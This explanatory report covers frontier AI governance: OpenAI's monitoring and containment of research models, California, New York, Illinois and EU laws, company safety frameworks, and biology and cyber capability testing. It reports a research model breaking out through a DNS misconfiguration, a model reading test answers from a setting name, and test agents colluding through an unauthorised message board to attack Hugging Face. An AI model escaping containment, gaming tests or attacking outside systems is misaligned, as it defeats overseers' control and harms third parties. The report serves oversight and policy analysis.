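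During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm by itself. Frontier training runs have no internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find the gaps. In the system OpenAI described in August, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were supposed to pause the activity.

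On 20 September, an OpenAI research model working on a search task exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its monitoring system now pages security staff and automatically stops the job if it detects that a research model has reached the internet. A central control system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

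OpenAI tests a model's alignment and how easily staff can monitor it before allowing internal use, which gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. During internal use, the model runs with the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that will apply to the public release. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

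Before public release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests and publishes the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. Outsiders also test the most capable models. Separately, four organisations agreed in November to assess models during training and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the arrangement but criticised its limits on access. As a further test, OpenAI's staff re-examine alerts from the months of internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed.

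After release, people and AI agents at OpenAI search for users who are misusing a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or copying its abilities into another model. They also look for cases where the model has acted against its instructions. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps if someone has split an attack into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI uses post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents in its later risk assessments, and Google does much the same. When a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if nobody was harmed, and any employee can propose that the company publish the case. If colleagues disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

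## How binding the frameworks are

OpenAI and Google wrote their own testing and review procedures, and either company could rewrite them next month. How binding a framework is depends on the kind of promise the company has made. If a company writes that it aims to test every new model for hacking ability before release, it has set a goal, and it only has to explain why if it misses it. If it writes that it will run the tests, it has made a public commitment, and breaking it would damage the company's reputation. If a law also requires the company to publish and follow its framework, breaking that commitment could lead to a fine. The company would still choose what to promise, unless the law set the standard, for example by specifying the tests or the highest acceptable risk.

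Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety projects that the company treats as goals rather than hard commitments, though it plans to grade its own progress openly. Most other current instruments are either public commitments or laws about companies following their own frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three American states with frontier AI laws by October: California, New York and Illinois.

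| Kind of obligation | Current instruments | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | It reports the failure |
| Public commitment | The Seoul commitments, Google's and OpenAI's frameworks, and the part of Anthropic's policy that applies whatever others do | Its reputation suffers |
| Legal duty to publish and follow one's own framework | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Civil penalties in California and New York |
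| Legal duty to reach a set standard | The EU's AI Act and its code of practice, in part | Fines |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law does not cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are, though a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

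The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below the one for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the law's definition is narrower in one respect, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who used a model to help with a cyberattack, but directed each step, could do $2 billion of damage without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

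SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and manage risks from their own internal use of models. It does not name any capability tests. When they release a new frontier model, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved no third-party evaluators could meet that last requirement by saying so.

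Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public has no right to see these summaries. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

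Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Suppose a developer's AI agents broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to report this only if a model had deceived the developer itself to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke would not count.

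Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and much less for the leading developers. The protection for employees who assess or manage these risks may be more useful, because without them outsiders would have little chance of learning that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run. An employer may not punish these employees for reporting its violations of the law to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

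### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law and much of the same wording. The official text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's law in several places.

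| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| The framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Schedule for summaries of internal risk | Three months, or another reasonable period the developer chooses | Three months, or another reasonable period the state agrees to |
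| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York also requires large developers to register with a new state office and pay for its work. The office can fine developers $1,000 a day for not registering, and can write further rules on reporting and publication. It opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported. The act's duties had not yet begun to apply in early December 2026.

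Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). In California, a draft of SB 53 included annual audits from 2030 (California State Assembly committee analysis, *SB 53*), but the legislature left them out of the final law. Those audits would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed every year.

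### The European code

The EU's rules cover more models. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also apply the rules to a model below it because of the model's capabilities. A company can show that it complies with the act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply with the act.

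As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act applied these duties from 2 August 2025. It allowed the Commission, from 2 August 2026, to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework illustrates what the code's safety and security chapter involves. OpenAI tests models against specific threats before release, assigns them to risk tiers and allows a safety margin. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it reviews the whole framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not followed the code, it must draw up a plan to fix this.

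These requirements govern process, and they make the code the closest thing to a set standard among the instruments now in force. A signatory can't leave out a subject it finds inconvenient. For instance, OpenAI's compliance framework covers manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention. The company still largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI promises to keep risk "within acceptable levels" without giving a figure.

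### Which document the law enforces

A developer in California can face a penalty for breaking "its own frontier AI framework". OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, which is separate from its better-known Preparedness Framework. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until adequate safeguards are specified. The Frontier Governance Framework does not repeat that promise, though it does include a promise not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. California's attorney general could therefore sue more easily over a reckless release than over a failure to halt development.

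Anthropic likewise meets its legal duties partly through a Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Voluntary documents can still have legal consequences. California and New York both forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore be liable if it falsely announced that it had paused training under its voluntary policy. A court might also read OpenAI's two frameworks together, since OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices.

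The compliance framework's definition of severe harm starts at roughly the Californian level, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet its upper two cyber tiers closely follow the wording of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote with damage of hundreds of billions of dollars in mind. A less capable model could presumably cause harm a hundred times smaller, so one would expect the compliance framework's thresholds to be lower.

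### How much the frameworks promise

A company required to follow its own framework has to do only what that framework demands. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, measured how demanding the frameworks were for the twelve companies that had published one by 2025. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following a scheme that Siméon Campos, a member of the group, had earlier proposed with colleagues. The criteria are grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

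The researchers gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and recorded the supporting passages from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each one. Some criteria count for more than others in the totals. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices that their peers already use.

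The median score was lowest for identifying risks, at 16%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet listed. On risk analysis and evaluation, the companies' best practices combined reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, because the companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions. Plans for dealing with a loss of control over a model mostly described research still to be done. The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, with a median of 20% and a combined best-practice score of 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

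These figures measure what companies have written down, so a company with excellent unpublished procedures could score 10%. The researchers warn that practice may differ from what is written, that they checked whether commitments were present but not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The results also predate the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google. Aviation is a strict standard for an industry this young, as Stelling and colleagues partly concede.

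The study's most troubling finding for the American laws is that most companies wrote that they "may consider" important actions such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". A promise to consider something is very hard to break, whereas a company that promises monthly tests can be caught missing one. A legal duty to follow one's framework therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove specific commitments from it. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California. New York requires detail and has the power to make rules, which could limit this weakening of commitments.

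The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. The laws do help with this. A large developer can still materially change its framework, but in California now, and in New York from January, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3.0

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0, released on 24 February. It planned to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's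 weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer. If Anthropic alone stopped to build safeguards, the others could carry on, and the least careful of them might end up setting the pace of development. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It further argued that no single company could implement some of the strongest safeguards, citing the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

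The old policy also gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to convince themselves that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger enormous costs or a pause. This argument is strong because the evidence has been so ambiguous. Anthropic says its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the results could not show that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.

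Critics reply that a commitment that gives way to competition restrains a company least when restraint would hurt its business most. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, fear that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Williams and Freund expect Anthropic to face much less trouble if it reports that the risk is too high and then justifies deployment anyway. A real pause would also have been convincing evidence that Anthropic believed its own warnings.

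However, the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They came to prefer an open change to a promise that the company would not keep. But they thought Anthropic could have offered easy new commitments in exchange, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed its most capable models.

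The change of starting point seems more important than the deletion of the word "pause". Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will adopt the strong ones if others do, or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both followed the old approach, they would keep strong safeguards because neither would lower them first. Under the new approach, both would stay at weaker safeguards while waiting for the other, even though each would be willing to do more. Anthropic has reduced this danger somewhat by promising a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards at comparable cost, but one company must still adopt them first.

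Anthropic's history suggests that other companies sometimes follow its lead, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did after its first framework. For the same reason, Williams and Freund worry that companies will copy the retreat without the new reports that came with it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading developer can stop some of its training for a couple of weeks and remain a leading developer. No company has tried a year-long pause, which is closer to what missing safeguards might require and would be a much harder test of Anthropic's theory.

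### Allowances for what competitors do

Google and OpenAI also have clauses about other developers. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause, although a phrase like "acceptable levels" is vague enough to allow the same reasoning.

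Google can compare a release with rivals' public models and need only match their security, whereas OpenAI has to stay ahead of the developer whose conduct it cites. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, if a decision to proceed rests partly on this kind of comparison.

Comparing added risk is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding one more model protects few people if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But suppose three companies each have a model that could help the same hundred criminals, and all three release it with weak safeguards. Each can truthfully argue that improving its own safeguards would achieve little while the other two models remain available, and all hundred criminals still get help. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk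 against competitors could weaken standards across developers in this way. OpenAI's condition slows the process, but a developer could stay slightly better than the least careful one while its own standards decline for a long time.

### Proposals for a common standard

A standard that applied to every developer would remove the main excuse for these clauses. Williams and Freund argue that by Anthropic's own logic, it should campaign harder for one. Anthropic's roadmap does include a plan for a "regulatory ladder", policies that would become stricter as risk increased.

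The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes on 15 May, would require large developers' frameworks to meet minimum standards. This would close the largest gap in the RAISE Act, which requires developers to follow their frameworks but lets them make those frameworks undemanding. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators in the U.S. Senate went further, with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

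The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. An earlier bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, even while states were converging on published safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing a comparable duty, a developer in California could again abandon its published framework without risking a penalty under SB 53.

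## How dangerous capabilities are tested

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish the results of their risk assessments but lets them choose the tests. They can choose from four main kinds. In an automated question set, a model answers fixed questions and software marks the answers. In an agent task, a model gets tools and a goal inside a closed environment, and a program determines whether it succeeded, for example by checking for a string of text that only an intruder could have read. In expert-led probing, specialists give the model problems that no ready-made test covers and judge the results themselves. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare what the two groups achieve.

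| Kind of test | What a good result shows | Cost and speed | Main difference from real life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | The model knows the relevant facts and can reason about a problem on paper | Expensive to write, but quick and cheap to repeat on each new model | Nobody has to carry out the answer |
| Agent task | The model can finish a defined job by itself | Minutes to hours per attempt, once someone has built the environment | The tester chose the job, and usually nobody is defending the target |
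| Expert-led probing | The model can do something new against a real target | Days or weeks of scarce specialists' time | It covers few targets, and outsiders can rarely repeat it |
| Controlled trial | The model changes what people can do | Months, or more than a year with preparation | The tasks are harmless substitutes, and newer models appear before the results |

Trials take much longer than question sets but don't always cost more. The largest biology trial so far cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run it. METR puts the cost of two well-known biology question sets at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

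A METR researcher proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether faster tests are still informative. Developers would use the faster tests for each release and tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial showed that the model was more dangerous than expected. This wouldn't work for a company that had published its model's weights, because it could not take them back.

### Question sets in biology

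OpenAI uses question sets to help decide whether a model could meaningfully help a novice with a known biological threat. It thinks one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment failed, so most of the questions are about fixing faulty experiments. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra's scores with thresholds based on how well experts did.

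| Question set | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology questions | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people usually pick up by doing the work, and seldom write down.

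How evaluators score refusals can decide a test's result. On the 60-question set, Astra's scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 mistakes. Counting those 16 as mistakes gives Astra 63%, well short of the threshold. OpenAI counts them as correct to get a cautious upper bound, which gives 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give 86% here (38 ÷ 44).

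Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI rated it High for biology as a precaution. OpenAI said laboratory trials might eventually change that conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the test sets because models now score too well on them for the results to be informative.

Testing for the Critical level is harder because the danger at that level is a new weapon, while a question set needs answers that are already known. OpenAI instead asks models to predict the results of real experiments, three of them unpublished. Astra scored below all four thresholds, which OpenAI set provisionally after surveying experts. OpenAI also ran the three unpublished tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, built not to refuse requests, and it scored below the thresholds too.

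A test can reveal answers even when its data is private. In an older test, a model had to say which of several proteins bind to a target without being told how many do. Some early versions of Astra inferred that only one did from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true".

### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Both groups first had four hours of training in using AI.

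The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They had five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a virus
- measuring a quantity of RNA

The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left irrelevant chemicals in the inventory. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

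The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. The trial therefore provides little direct evidence about the models of December 2026, which are more than a year newer.

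The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly have been from under 2% to about 17%.

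That range is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

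There were some signs of a moderate benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have given no benefit.

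### Why good answers did not make good biologists

AI seems to help novices a great deal with written and computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of these problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores available.

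Both results can be correct because the studies measured different things. A written problem ends with a correct answer, but a novice in a laboratory still has to recognise the right chemical, keep the sample free of contamination and notice when something has gone wrong. Each stage adds another chance of failure. If a job has five stages and a novice has a 60% chance of passing each, about 8% of novices will finish. Raising the chance to 90% on one stage would increase that to about 12%.

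People also get less from a model than an automated test does. Zhang found that the model often did better alone than with a novice in charge. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful technique.

Some of the models' advice was wrong, so the results do not show that hands-on skill is a barrier that better models cannot remove. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer.

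According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but many also asked for several wrong ones and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only these 29 people raises the success rate for the hands-on stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

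If better advice had led all 60 people to choose the right approach and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. Citing the 2025 trial as evidence that current models are safe therefore means relying on errors that developers have since partly fixed.

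OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data instead of the tidy images that scientists select for publication. This is slightly closer to real work, but the test involves no physical lab work, so it can't replace another hands-on trial.

### OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra

Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones because a model can carry out a whole cyberattack itself. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra using agent tasks and expert-led tests, and relied mostly on the expert-led tests.

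The best-known agent task was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives the faulty code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, and tries to build a working exploit. It earns credit for each checkpoint it reaches, up to 16, the last of which is running its own code on the target. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort setting.

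That score has two weaknesses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit, so a model that succeeds once in five tries gets the same score as one that never fails. More seriously, OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra's training data included material about these flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. A real attacker could do the same on an outdated browser, but the result shows little about how Astra would handle a flaw that was not in its training data.

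OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data cut-off. Astra gained full control much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported. These are better evidence of skill than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised them.

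Astra also outperformed Sol on other agent tasks. In one, OpenAI turned 19 privately written programs that no model could have seen before into 262 puzzles in analysing software without its source code. Given four attempts at each, Astra solved 99% and Sol 69%. In another, OpenAI asked the models to break 22 pieces of software similar to those it uses internally, nearly all through previously unknown flaws. Astra broke ten and Sol broke one.

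In the expert-led tests, OpenAI tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that are both widely used and hardened against attack. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. Security experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Specialists in this kind of test would normally help the model as much as possible, but OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do without that help because its Critical level requires a model to work without human intervention.

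Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In both cases it relied on flaws it had discovered itself. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and did not publish the products' names.

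### Which results support the Critical rating

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by exploiting zero-days or by devising a new kind of attack. ExploitBench tests neither, because it gives the model a known flaw. In the replacement set, only the two unexpected zero-days support the rating. The strongest evidence is the expert-led work, in which Astra succeeded against both real targets, though two is a small sample.

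Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI with its own challenges. The results support the claim that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, but they do not confirm the claim about the best-protected systems. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. It found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

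Evidence closer to the other route to Critical came three months after OpenAI's decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts had reviewed the network's security design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, so a model had to find its own.

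EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts and that a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12. Sol failed every time. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

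The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test measured the model's ability rather than what a member of the public could do with the released product.

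Neither Irregular nor AISI repeated OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests, and outsiders would struggle to repeat them without knowing which products OpenAI used. The makers of those products can check the flaws, but a bug report cannot show them whether Astra worked without help. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate, since the rating delayed the company's own release. Zero Energy also makes the decision look well founded.

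In a controlled trial reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. They found mostly insignificant differences in how many people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks.

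Those participants used older models, such as o3 and GPT-5. Half of the people with AI also had requests refused, whereas the participants in the biology trial used models without safety classifiers. The larger problem is that this kind of trial measures how well a person works with a model. Once a model can complete an attack from a single instruction, the person's skill hardly matters, and a trial with 2025 models does little to predict that change.

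### Measuring automated AI research

Developers test whether models can automate AI research by giving them agent tasks, and can also track whether their own work is speeding up. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra scored 78%. It also did better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below its High threshold in this domain, but noted that the small training task does not show whether a model could design and run training at the frontier.

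Agent tasks leave out much of what slows research down. In a test, someone has already chosen the problem, supplied the computer and decided what counts as success. Researchers spend much of their time making those choices or waiting for enough computing power to try an idea. A model could pass every debugging test and barely change a company's overall progress if the main constraint were good ideas or chips. The thresholds partly concern the overall rate of progress, so it makes sense to measure that rate directly.

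In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These two figures suggest that research was not close to automated, although the share of code written by AI might have given that impression.

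Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on an index of AI progress, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. That may well be right, but a single index can't separate those causes from help by AI. But in late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have been using a looser standard. Outsiders can't tell without the data behind the index.

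### When the test causes the harm

In a cyber test, evaluators ask a capable model to break into a system. They often switch off the model's normal safeguards so that these don't hide its ability. If the test environment has a flaw, the model may break into a system other than the intended target.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known flaws into working exploits, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. METR investigated the following month and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

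The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. They had a hard task and the skills to get around obstacles, and they treated the test environment as another obstacle. OpenAI later judged from further tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the model was more dangerous during its safety test than it would have been in those products. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

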